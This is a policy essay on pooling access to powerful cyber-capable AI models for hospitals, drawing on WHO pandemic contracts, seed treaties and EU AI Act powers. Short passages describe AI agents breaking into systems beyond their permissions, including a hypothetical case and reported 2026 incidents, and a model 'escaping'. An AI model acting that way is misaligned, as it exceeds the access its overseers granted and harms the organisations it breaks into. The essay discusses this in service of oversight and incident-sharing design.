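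A sensible contract would therefore divide the set-aside. The developer would supply most of it at night, when routine searches of old software cost it little, and keep a smaller part in reserve for emergencies at any hour, such as an attack on a hospital. Without that reserve, the developer could deliver the full 2 per cent every night and leave the pool with no capacity for an emergency during the day.

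Another problem is that the developer sets its own list prices. It could double them, give ordinary customers a 50 per cent discount and charge the pool 40 per cent of the new price, which is 80 per cent of what everyone else pays. Tying the pool's price to the average that customers actually pay would prevent this. The pool also needs its own budget. In the example, it has to find $73 million a year for the discounted half, and any tokens it cannot afford will go back on sale.

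### Why share at all: the benefit-sharing proposals

The nearest proposals to such a set-aside come from research on AI benefit-sharing, which usually concerns economic development rather than safety.

A report by Dennis and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, gives three reasons for governments and companies to share. AI could speed up growth in poorer countries, but high prices may delay that growth. In January 2025, a year of ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. Sharing could also give countries more control over a technology that a few foreign companies now dominate. And the leading AI states could use sharing to win allies or persuade other governments to adopt safety rules.

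The report divides what companies could share into development resources, access to finished systems, and money. A shared stock of computing capacity could work like CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members share the cost of equipment none would build alone. A data trust could license training data to developers in return for a percentage of the revenue. Companies could also charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, although customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price. A pool could largely avoid that problem because its manager would know who each user was.

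Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that prices are falling and free models are spreading, so the market may widen access considerably without help. That is a good reason not to subsidise ordinary chatbots, but it applies much less to a pool of restricted models, which the hospitals cannot simply buy. Access also achieves little without the things people need to use it, such as reliable internet, which about a third of the world's people lack. For similar reasons, Ho and colleagues questioned whether their Frontier AI Collaborative would help poor communities more than other kinds of development aid.

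The most serious objection for a recipient country is dependence. A country that builds its public services on a foreign model gives the model's home state leverage over it. A legal duty to supply would help only if it bound the home state as well as the company.

In December 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025). It defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework's three pillars are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The third pillar limits the second, since a state that wants the technology also has to help contain it.

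The group's more specific ideas came from a workshop held before the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposed public AI infrastructure that would offer computing credits, multilingual datasets and models with downloadable weights, under licences with built-in safeguards. It also suggested reviewing AI's harms and benefits in developing countries and creating patent pools, in which owners license their inventions together, as some drug companies have done for essential medicines.

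Releasing models for download suits the uses the workshop had in mind, such as farming advice and teaching, but would not be appropriate for a model that can hack into hospital systems. Patent pools would not help much with restricted models either, because outsiders cannot run them without the weights.

Neither proposal sets a percentage or places an enforceable duty on companies, but the security argument for sharing could support such a duty. ICT4Peace (2026), an organisation that works on technology and peace, argues that a binding regime on extreme AI risks will win broad support only if it includes access. It compares this to the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which paired restrictions with a promise to share peaceful technology. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes a similar trade, in which allies would receive monitored access to advanced American models in return for preventing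 the spread of AI weapons. It identifies the difficulty as convincing allies that the access will continue. A statute requiring American companies to provide that access would be harder to reverse than a president's promise, though Congress could still repeal it.

### Does a pool spread dangerous capability?

The main argument against a pool of powerful models is that it gives more people the means to do harm. Dennis and colleagues say this harm could outweigh the benefits. Misuse would cross borders and could hurt poorer countries most, because they have fewer resources to respond. Sharing the means to develop AI could also bring more competitors to the frontier, and each might cut back on safety testing to keep up.

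The objection is strongest against sharing model weights and weakest against sharing findings, such as a warning that a particular program needs an update. Dennis and colleagues recommend structured access, in which the model is hosted and users are limited in what they can do with it. In a summary of their report, Clare, Manning and Dennis add that sharing defensive applications probably carries fewer risks than other kinds of sharing.

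Searching for software flaws is defensive only in the right hands, however. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) therefore proposes that developers adjust access to both the model and the user:

- For lower-risk capabilities, the developer promotes access as widely as possible and may release the model openly. This encourages new products, but attackers can use the model too.
- For medium-risk capabilities, it manages access, checking users' identities and controlling which functions each of them gets. This is complicated to run and slows adoption.
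- For the highest-risk capabilities, it denies access by default and admits a few defenders after rigorous vetting. Most organisations then get no direct benefit.

Some defenders get access even in the strictest tier. *Asymmetry by Design* argues that excluding all of them would also be dangerous, because determined attackers can steal a model, build their own or use an open one that is only slightly behind. Defenders would then face AI-assisted attacks without comparable tools.

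The scheme ranks defenders by how much society depends on them and how securely they can handle the tools. This is a good answer to the claim that a pool must either give everyone the tools or help no one, but it works less well for hospitals. A hospital network is important but may be insecure, for the same reasons that it needs help. If the pool admits it, a criminal who steals an employee's password might gain access to a flaw-finding model as well as the hospital's records.

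*Asymmetry by Design* describes an example scheme in which a trusted operator, such as a government, keeps a powerful model to itself and uses it to test other organisations' defences. Hospitals, for example, would receive a list of their weaknesses without getting access to the model. A company could meet its pool obligation by supplying the operator with capacity, which would largely answer the objection that sharing spreads dangerous capability. The operator would need enough staff to serve everyone who qualified, and the hospitals would have to trust it with their code.

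### Sharing findings without the raw record

Sharing data takes almost no computing capacity, but a careless release can do irreversible harm. The most useful records help others prevent the same failure. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests, for example, that developers with long experience of attacking their own models to find weaknesses could help others design such tests. Developers that have found ways to prevent malicious use could also share their methods.

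Suppose an AI agent breaks into a system nobody told it to access. Other developers would benefit from knowing what task it had, what permissions it held, how staff noticed and what stopped it. The full log may also include the user's name and messages, passwords the agent found and patient records it opened. It contains the exact commands that worked, which an attacker could copy.

Deleting names would not make the log safe to publish, because a date, a town and a rare illness can identify a patient, and the commands in it would still work. The pool's manager could instead publish a short finding: an agent with permission to install software used that permission to reach an outside server, and a block on unapproved connections would have prevented this. A developer can act on that finding without seeing the log.

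The manager should share different kinds of records in different ways. For an unrepaired software flaw, the manager should tell the maintainer first and publish the details once a fix is available. Attack indicators have to reach defenders within hours, so an automatic feed to vetted users makes more sense than a report. These indicators can include internet addresses, which may count as personal data under EU law. For patterns across many incidents, the manager can publish totals and leave out any group so small that readers could identify the company or patient.

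Researchers sometimes need details that a summary leaves out. The pool can let them run their analysis on the manager's machines and then release only the results, after someone has checked that no raw records are hidden in them. A secure enclave, a sealed environment that hides data even from the machine's operator, could add protection. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools must become more efficient and easier to use before anyone can rely on them at scale.

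Evaluation results are harder to summarise safely because the finding itself may need to be kept secret. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes that developers report early signs of a dangerous capability to government AI safety institutes before release, rather than to the public. The institutes would protect the information more strictly as the capability approached an agreed danger threshold, and would classify it if necessary. They would share it with foreign counterparts that could guarantee adequate security.

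Reporting findings to a government protects the information well but could defeat the purpose of an international pool. Once the government classifies a finding, hospitals abroad may never hear of it, even though the company has fulfilled its duty by reporting it. One remedy is to require a second, unclassified notice with instructions for defenders but no explanation of how the attack works.

### Keeping the pool secure

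A successful pool would attract attackers. If its manager collected the results of every hospital's search for flaws, a single break-in would reveal which hospitals had unrepaired flaws and where.

The best protection is for the manager to hold as little information as possible. To enforce a quota, it needs to know who qualifies and how many tokens they have used, but it does not need their code or the list of flaws. The hospital and the model's host can exchange those directly, and the host should delete them after an agreed period. The host would still see the code while running the model, so the duty should forbid the company to train on it or use it for any other purpose.

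Several safeguards that Charnock and colleagues recommend for evaluators would also suit a pool. Staff should see only what their jobs require, and the person who approves users should not be able to read those users' results. Accounts should expire unless someone renews them, and the system should log every action.

The pool also needs a rule for emergencies. If an attacker takes over one hospital's account, the company must be able to suspend that account without waiting for the manager's permission. But if the company could suspend the whole pool whenever it suspected misuse, it could easily evade its obligation. The rule could let the company block a single account immediately, but require it to show the manager evidence within a day or two to keep the block in place.

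## Contracts that exchange supply for something the company needs

A company is more likely to accept a duty to supply a pool if it gets something it needs in return. Makers of flu vaccine need samples of dangerous new flu viruses, which laboratories in a World Health Organization (WHO) network collect and distribute. To get the samples, companies sign a contract to give WHO a share of their pandemic products or some other help.

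Countries first agree that an international body will set the terms on which outsiders get an input such as virus samples. The body then offers the input to any company that signs its contract. A company that signs must provide what it promised, as it would for a customer, and the body can claim it through the procedure set out in the contract.

A contract binds a company because the company itself has consented, even if its home state has not joined a treaty or no treaty exists. WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011 as a non-binding resolution, but the contracts that companies sign under it are legally binding. The United States left WHO in January 2026, and its departure did not cancel any contract between WHO and an American company. The US government could still block exports of the vaccine, as it blocked foreign access to Anthropic's models.

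### The flu contract

The framework grew out of a dispute over bird flu. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending WHO samples of the H5N1 virus, objecting that foreign companies used the samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the framework, countries share such viruses quickly, and the companies that use them provide something in return.

Laboratories in WHO's network exchange samples under a standard material transfer agreement, a fixed-form contract under which a user receives biological material and accepts duties in return. Recipients outside the network sign a different version, known as SMTA2. In the original text that WHO attached to the framework, makers of vaccines or antiviral drugs choose at least two of six commitments:

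| Option | What the manufacturer promises |
|---|---|
| A1 | Donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it produces it |
| A2 | Reserve at least 10 per cent for WHO at affordable prices |
| A3 | Donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral treatment |
| A4 | Reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices |
| A5 | License its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms, with affordable royalties |
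| A6 | License its technology without royalties, either to those manufacturers or to WHO |

The 10 per cent is a starting point, because a footnote lets WHO and each manufacturer agree on anything from 5 to 20 per cent. Both vaccine percentages apply to "real time" production, meaning doses as they leave the factory, so WHO does not have to wait until richer customers have received theirs.

If a company makes 50 million doses a month and chooses A1 and A2 at 10 per cent each, WHO gets 5 million free doses a month and can buy another 5 million. A second company of the same size might choose A5 and a 5 per cent reservation under A2. It would donate nothing and reserve 2.5 million doses a month, though its licences might eventually let factories elsewhere make many more. Letting each company pick the options that cost it least makes signing easier, but WHO cannot know how much vaccine it will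 get until it has negotiated with every manufacturer.

Other recipients have lighter obligations. A maker of diagnostic tests commits to provide either test kits, a licence, or support for laboratories in developing countries, and a university only has to consider contributing.

WHO also has to know who has the virus. According to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*, each shipment carries a notice that the recipient must sign the contract, and a public online system records where the material goes. Recipients can normally pass it on only to others who have signed. A company could still try to benefit without signing, for instance by paying another organisation to work with the virus. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022) records that WHO's members amended the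 contract in 2019 so that some indirect uses also require a signature.

A bigger gap is that the contract covers physical virus material but not genetic sequence data. A company that can design a vaccine from a published sequence may never need a sample.

Disputes that WHO and a company cannot settle by negotiation go to binding arbitration on conditions both accept. WHO keeps its immunity from national courts. The standard text leaves other terms to negotiation, including governing law, liability, termination and force majeure (events that excuse a party from performing). The force majeure clause a company negotiates therefore partly determines whether it would owe WHO anything if its government banned vaccine exports.

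### What WHO has secured

WHO's page on the contracts lists 15 with makers of vaccines and antivirals, two with large diagnostics manufacturers and 76 with academic and research institutions. The institutions did not have to contribute, but 29 offered something, usually training. A more recent WHO page, *15 years of PIP implementation*, gives a total of more than 100 contracts, which have secured about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production. WHO has also secured up to 5 million courses of antiviral treatment and, as of December 2025, 250,000 diagnostic kits.

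Getting 11 per cent from so few manufacturers is an achievement, especially as the framework could not compel any of them to sign. But no company has had to deliver its share, because the world has not had a flu pandemic since 2009. The "secured" doses may also not all be free, because a manufacturer that chose A2 has promised only to sell them at an affordable price.

These contracts cover influenza viruses, so COVID-19 did not test them, but it did show how an international pool can lose its supply. In 2021, India held back vaccine exports during a severe wave of infections at home. COVAX, the international vaccine pool, had been relying on an Indian manufacturer and ran short.

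Under the framework, WHO has already collected $350 million in "partnership contributions", annual payments from companies that use its flu laboratories, and has supported 86 countries. These payments, which are separate from the promises in SMTA2, suggest that companies will pay for a service they use every year, at least when there are few enough companies for WHO to identify them.

### What article 12 fixes and what it leaves open

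After COVID-19, WHO's members tried to extend the exchange from flu to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Article 12 establishes a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system and leaves the details to an annex.

In the text reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), each "participating manufacturer" would sign a contract giving WHO rapid access to part of its vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency. The target is 20 per cent of the manufacturer's real-time production, and it must donate at least 10 per cent of production. A company making 50 million doses a month would therefore donate at least 5 million of them. It would reserve the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices, but the text allows "flexibility based on the nature and capacity" of each manufacturer.

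| Term | Status in article 12 |
|---|---|
| A legally binding contract with WHO | Fixed |
| A donation of at least 10 per cent of production | Fixed minimum |
| A total of 20 per cent | Target |
| The price of the reserved share | "Affordable", with no formula |
| Which manufacturers participate | Left to the annex |
| When the duty starts | When WHO determines that there is a pandemic emergency |

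Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025), a publication of the Geneva Graduate Institute, calls this bargain a fixed commitment and one of developing countries' key requests. Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports those countries' positions in the talks, considers the 20 per cent weakly framed. The commitment is fixed for the donation but weakly framed for the 20 per cent total.

Much more depends on the definition of "participating", which a footnote leaves to the annex. If it means companies that volunteer, a manufacturer can keep all its doses by staying out. If it covers every manufacturer that uses pathogens or data from the system, a manufacturer can stay out only by going without them, as under the flu framework.

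Under Article 12, a company would owe doses only after signing a contract. Although the article uses the word "shall" about manufacturers, that sentence sets out what the annex must provide and does not itself impose a duty on companies.

The duty would also start late. Third World Network objects that the agreement's only concrete commitment for manufacturers applies after WHO has declared a pandemic emergency. For a public health emergency of international concern, which is a lower level of alarm, the annex need only contain "options" for access. The agreement sets no percentage for those options, though they could be generous.

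The dispute over one contract is holding up the Pandemic Agreement, because under article 31 countries cannot sign the agreement until WHO's members have adopted the annex. The agreement then needs sixty ratifications to enter into force.

### Why the annex is unfinished

WHO's members missed their first deadline and, on 22 May 2026, gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) explains the dispute. It appeared in the Geneva Telegram of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The new mandate expressly includes developing "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO", which leaves less room for a voluntary system. The members still disagree about how much of each contract to settle in advance.

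Developing countries want complete standard contracts in the annex. In December 2025, more than 80 countries with around three-quarters of the world's population proposed three, according to Ramakrishnan and Shashikant (2026), in *WHO*, a report for Third World Network. The EU replied that the drafts had become outdated and overlapped with the annex. Ramakrishnan and Shashikant's sources say developed countries would rather have the annex set only minimum terms and have WHO negotiate separately with each commercial user.

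A standard contract would spare WHO from bargaining alone with a company that had the only effective vaccine. It would also assure each manufacturer that its rivals had accepted the same terms. The EU and other industrialised countries worry that blanket duties starting at the earliest stage of research would slow science and burden small companies. Some users might then try to avoid the system.

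Developing countries cite the flu contract as a precedent, but it only partly supports their position, because its list of commitments is standard while the quantities and many of the legal terms are negotiable. A similar compromise could work for PABS if the annex fixed the donation and the method of settling disputes, and let WHO negotiate delivery schedules and licences.

The members also disagree about who should be able to see genetic sequences, and whether those users should have to give their names. A scientist can use GenBank, a large public database, without registering. If a vaccine company gets a PABS sequence this way, WHO may never learn that the company used it. Developing countries want users to register and accept a data access agreement. The EU, Norway, Japan and Switzerland, among others, oppose this and say it would be technically difficult.

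When database managers briefed the negotiators in July, most proposed using AI to search patent applications, regulatory documents and publications for sequence identification numbers. They later agreed that such searches would be difficult, and that even a successful one would identify a company only after it had used the data. Ramakrishnan and Shashikant report that delegates from developing countries left convinced that registration was feasible. Their account favours those delegates, but the technology for requiring users to log in to a database is well established. The main difficulty is that a registered database gives WHO little control while the same sequence is available anonymously elsewhere.

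Open access has practical benefits too. *Statement on PABS Instrument* (2026), from the drug industry's international federation, IFPMA, warned that the shift away from open access could undermine the scientific response to outbreaks. The federation's members would also avoid some obligations under an open system, but that does not make the warning wrong. Pathoplexus, a database that lets scientists restrict the use of their data for a limited time, took a middle position. Health Policy Watch's *Africa Asserts Itself as WHO Pandemic Agreement Talks Resume* reports that the database's representative acknowledged its model did not yet resolve the question of benefits from commercial use.

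### The federated and hybrid models

In July 2026, the Africa Group and the EU each proposed a complete system. Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks*, describes both.

Under the Africa Group's federated model, each country keeps its pathogen samples and data. A user registers once with a central catalogue, which sends each request to the country or regional centre that holds the data. The analysis runs there, and only the results leave. A manufacturer would also have to sign a contract with WHO to donate 10 per cent of the resulting products and supply another 10 per cent at cost. These terms would be stricter than article 12, which makes the full 20 per cent a target and requires only affordable prices.

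Critics, including the EU, say that a centralised system could slow research. In response, the Africa Group's proposal cites a similar European network across 22 countries that responds to queries in about 5 to 30 minutes. This is good evidence that the design can work quickly, but an outbreak may begin in a country whose laboratories lack the staff and equipment to respond at that speed.

The EU's hybrid model builds on the many channels scientists already use to share sequences. It would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with duties that vary by user and level of emergency. Physical samples would move through a laboratory network coordinated by WHO. Alexandra Finch of the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention thinks the model reflects how scientists work and could attract more contributors, if the duties to share benefits are enforceable. Sangeeta Shashikant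 of Third World Network objects that the model would let some users obtain materials without owing anything and would promote anonymous access to data.

Buder finds that the two models, though rivals, both include the laboratory network, recognised databases, binding contracts and permanent identifiers that link a sample to its sequence. An identifier can show where a sequence came from, but a company using the sequence owes nothing unless it has also accepted a contract.

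The negotiators have also discussed whether to admit laboratories in countries that do not join the Pandemic Agreement. The EU was not worried about sharing with these laboratories, because their contracts with WHO would govern what they did. Some other members opposed admitting them. The EU's argument is legally sound, but the objectors may reasonably ask why a country's laboratories should benefit from the system if the country does not accept the obligations of a party.

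In September, the negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and what kinds of laboratories and databases should take part, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*. They met again in November, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) announced on the 13th that they still aimed to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027. Boursorama's AFP report, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, mentions progress on both access and benefits and three more rounds of talks in January, February and March.

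### When should the company sign?

Developing countries want companies to sign before they receive a sample or sequence, while they still need something from the system. Once a company has a patented vaccine and governments waiting to buy it, it has much less reason to promise doses to WHO. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) report in *WHA79*, written for Third World Network, that the Africa Group called waiting until then "procrastination". South Africa's delegate said that good intentions would not get anyone vaccinated.

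Signing early also gives WHO and the company time to plan. They can agree on delivery schedules and prices before a pandemic, when no one knows which company's vaccine will succeed. A company can more easily promise a share of a vaccine it may never make than a share of one that every government wants.

Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a non-profit that campaigns on access to medicines, thinks this strategy relies on the wrong input. Its briefing note for the September talks, *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), argues that control over pathogens and data does not provide reliable leverage, because companies can often get them elsewhere. Proving that a company used a particular sequence may also be impractical, and restricting access could hinder the research that produces vaccines.

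The development of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine supports KEI's objection. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine from that sequence within days. If WHO had required companies to sign a contract before receiving its copy of the sequence, Moderna could have used the public one.

The objection is weaker for physical samples. A laboratory that wants to test a vaccine may need the live virus, and few laboratories can handle it safely. Countries could also publish their sequences only through registered databases, which would make the PABS system harder to avoid. But a single country that published its sequences openly could undo much of this, and it might have strong reasons to during an outbreak.

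Knowledge Ecology International's *IGWG 7* (2026) proposes that governments instead attach the sharing duty to the registration and sale of products. This approach works no matter how a company got its data.

### Seeds and genetic data

The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, in force since 2004, gives plant breeders access to shared collections of crops such as wheat and rice, and it relies on contracts for enforcement. A breeder who wants seed signs a standard contract with the supplier, often a public gene bank.

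If the breeder later sells a variety that contains the material and prevents others from using that variety for research and breeding, for instance through a patent, it must pay into an international fund. Under the contract's basic formula, it owes 0.77 per cent of sales. If others can use the variety freely, payment is voluntary. This gives breeders a reason to share their varieties instead of paying, but new varieties take years to develop, so the fund may not receive money for a long time.

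The gene bank has little reason to pursue a breeder for money that will go to someone else. The contract therefore lets a third-party beneficiary enforce the terms, although it did not sign. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) performs this role on behalf of the treaty's members. It can request information from the gene bank and the breeder, and start a dispute that may end in binding arbitration.

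An AI pool could use the same arrangement. Suppose a national data agency supplied medical data to a developer, which promised a hospital pool flaw-finding access in return. The agency might lose interest in that promise after receiving its own payment. If the contract gave the pool's manager FAO's role, the manager could pursue the promised access if the developer withheld it, without being a party to the contract.

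The Cali Fund does not require companies to sign anything. Governments agreed to create it at a UN biodiversity conference in Cali, Colombia, in 2024, to collect money from companies that profit from genetic sequence data. The fund asks companies to contribute based on their industry and size rather than tracing each sequence, which would be hard because just three linked public databases record 34 million downloads a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments*. The suggested payment is 1 per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of turnover.

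Payments are voluntary, and the fund had received only $10,588 by 10 November 2026, although its designers had mentioned $1 billion a year. The first of its five contributors, the British AI firm TierraViva AI, paid $1,000. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* lists two others, the British company Prozomix, which paid $5,000, and the Belgian company E-BIOM, which paid $1,085. No major drug, farming or biotechnology company had contributed.

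Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French research institute, explains that a company may ask why it should pay if its competitors don't. Companies also want certificates confirming that a payment covers their use of the data, so that they do not have to pay again in another country. Better certificates might help, but companies could still download the same data without paying, which is the basic problem. At their summit in Armenia, governments deferred decisions on the fund's rules until 2028.

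WHO's flu programme has raised far more than the Cali Fund, partly because it deals with a small industry that depends on its laboratories every year. The Cali Fund has 21,690 possible contributors in 100 countries, according to a London School of Economics study that Asianet Newsable cites. Most of them have no continuing relationship with the fund, and it cannot cut off their access if they refuse to pay.

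### What an AI developer might sign for

An AI version of the flu contract would need to offer an input that developers cannot easily get elsewhere and that the pool's manager can withhold from those who do not sign. The input must also be worth more to developers than what they give up. In the earlier example, a 2 per cent set-aside cost the developer $292 million a year, and few public bodies can offer anything worth that much. They might do better to ask for less access or for incident records.

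| Input | Where else a developer can get it | Who might sign |
|---|---|---|
| Published data | Usually a direct download, which it may already have made | Almost no one |
| Protected data, such as health records | Few sources, often of lower quality | Developers of specialised models |
| Subsidised computing | Commercial cloud providers or its own data centres | Start-ups, universities and small developers |
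| Government threat information | Security firms for some of it, but not the classified part | Developers of powerful models |

Publishing data weakens the supplier's influence even more than publishing gene sequences does. A vaccine company may need a new sample when a virus changes, but a developer can keep using its copy of a dataset indefinitely. If that copy became outdated, new data would give the supplier some continuing influence.

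Health records are a better input because their holders can refuse access. A health service could let a developer train a medical model on its records in return for defensive access for hospitals. The Africa Group's idea of running the analysis where the data is held would also help, although the trained model would still leave the site, and it may have memorised parts of the records. Privacy law would limit what the health service could offer, and patients might object to exchanging their data for hospital security. A company with an excellent flaw-finding model may also have no interest in medicine.

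Subsidised computing would appeal to many more organisations. A public supercomputing centre could ask a start-up to give the pool some access to any model it trained there, or to share its safety tests. This condition would be easy to administer, since the centre already decides who gets time on its machines. But the largest developers, which have the models the hospitals most want, can buy their own chips. Contracts with small developers might still produce useful tools in a few years, if some of those developers grow.

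Government threat information is probably the strongest of these inputs for a large developer. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign group is trying to steal the developer's model weights, or may have classified knowledge that helps the developer test whether its model could assist a weapons programme. No private supplier can fully replace this information, and the developer continually needs new warnings.

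But governments hold this information, and they seldom let an international body decide who gets it. An American developer can get warnings from the US government without dealing with a pool. Withholding news of an attack from a developer that has not signed could also endanger the public, because thieves might take the model and use it against the hospitals that the contract was meant to protect. Countries that withhold virus samples face a similar problem, since they may delay a vaccine that they need themselves. An agency could avoid this danger by giving urgent warnings to everyone and reserving regular briefings and joint testing for companies that sign.

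The flu contract's timetable would need to change for AI. WHO reviews its contracts with manufacturers at least every four years, while Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about seven months. If a contract named one model, the company would soon be supplying an obsolete one. The duty to supply should also apply before an emergency is declared, because hospitals need to find flaws before an attack.

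The pool could supply what companies need if developers wanted to learn from one another's failures. Each would file its own incident records and receive those of the others. A developer that stopped filing would lose access to new reports, so the manager could respond to a breach without going to court. Such an exchange could start with a few companies and would become more valuable as others joined. Its main weakness is that disclosure may harm a developer with the most serious incidents more than the other records would help it, and that developer could file harmless records to keep its membership. The manager would need a right to check the records against the company's internal logs. Hospitals could receive warnings drawn from the records, but developers could take part without offering them a model.

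## Statutes that oblige companies to open models or contribute data

A statute binds every company in the class that the legislature defines, including developers that want nothing from a pool and so have no reason to sign a contract with its manager.

A statute can cover foreign companies that sell in the legislature's territory. As the law firm Bird & Bird explains in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the EU's AI Act covers any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is established. A developer from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it whom the regulator can contact.

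The Act already gives officials deep access to powerful models. The hospital network needs to know whether those officials could pass any of that access on to others.

### What the Commission can demand under the AI Act

The Act's strictest duties concern general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm in the EU. According to a European Commission summary, developers must notify the Commission of these models, evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers and has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the Act set out the powers.

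Under article 91, the Commission can request the technical documents that a developer must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. It can also request information for the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, if the panel shows that it needs the information for its work. Each request must state its purpose and a deadline.

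If the documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model under article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission require access to a model through an API, as well as to its source code, its weights and the machines that host it. The Commission can also ask for everything the developer's own employees can see, and for the ability to change the state of the system during a test. Such access matches or exceeds the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues recommend for the most serious evaluations.

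The regulation also blocks some easy ways to comply in form only. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the service, so a developer cannot satisfy the order with a version that takes an hour to answer. It can also require the developer to turn off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are testing.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if the evidence at first sight shows a breach.

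The European Commission's *Recital 167* explains that everyone involved in applying the Act must keep what they obtain confidential, including trade secrets and information that affects public security. Article 78 makes this a duty and also requires authorities to request only what they strictly need and to delete data once they no longer need it.

| Provision | Trigger | Who receives something | Permitted use | Sanction |
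|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 91, information | The Commission needs it to assess compliance, or the scientific panel justifies a request | The Commission, and the panel where it asked | Assessing compliance, or the panel's tasks | A fine for refusing, or for false or incomplete answers |
| Article 92, evaluation | Information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | The AI Office and its appointed experts | Testing compliance or investigating the risk | A fine for withholding access |
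| Article 93, measures | The Commission considers a measure necessary and appropriate | Nobody: the developer changes or withdraws the model | Compliance and reduction of risk | A fine for not carrying out the measure |
| Article 78, confidentiality | Someone obtains information while applying the Act | Nobody beyond those who need it for that work | The official task only | An expert can lose the appointment, and officials answer under staff rules |

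Article 101 sets the maximum fine for developers at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase it.

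These powers give the regulator access to a model, but they do not create a pool. If the AI Office obtained full access to the flaw-finding model to check its safeguards, it could test whether the model can break into a test network. It could not lend its account to the hospitals, because article 92 allows access only for an evaluation, and the hospitals want to use the model rather than evaluate it. The Act also does not set aside any capacity for outsiders.

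The hospitals might still get a warning. Article 78 leaves authorities free to issue warnings and lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. A regulator in the hospitals' country could therefore learn what an evaluation found, but neither it nor the Commission has to tell the hospitals.

Article 93 could also help create a pool, in a limited way. If a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding. A developer whose model made cyberattacks easier could offer early access to defenders, such as hospitals, arguing that this reduces the harm. A binding commitment would be much harder to abandon than the pledges of 2026. But the developer has to make the offer, and the Commission has to accept that helping hospitals counts as reducing the model's risk.

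### Models kept off the European market

The Act's reach depends on "placing on the market", which means first supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU. The supply must be part of a commercial activity, though it can be free of charge. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* shows.

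A developer that supplies its flaw-finding model only to American organisations has therefore probably not placed it on the EU market, even if it sells other models there. Supplying the model commercially to one European bank would probably count as placing it on the market. A model used only internally can also come under the Act if that use is essential to a product the developer sells to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. Recital 97 suggests this by exempting internal use only where neither condition applies.

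The incidents of summer 2026 made this gap urgent, because some of the agents that broke into other companies' systems ran on models still being tested. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on a Chinese business site, argues that the duties to document, evaluate and report presuppose a model on the market. On that view, the drafters had finished products in mind and left out the testing stage.

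The Commission reads the Act more broadly. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official accepted that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but said they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official cited the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This argument is hard to reconcile with the Act's text, because a developer whose agent escapes has not supplied anyone with a model.

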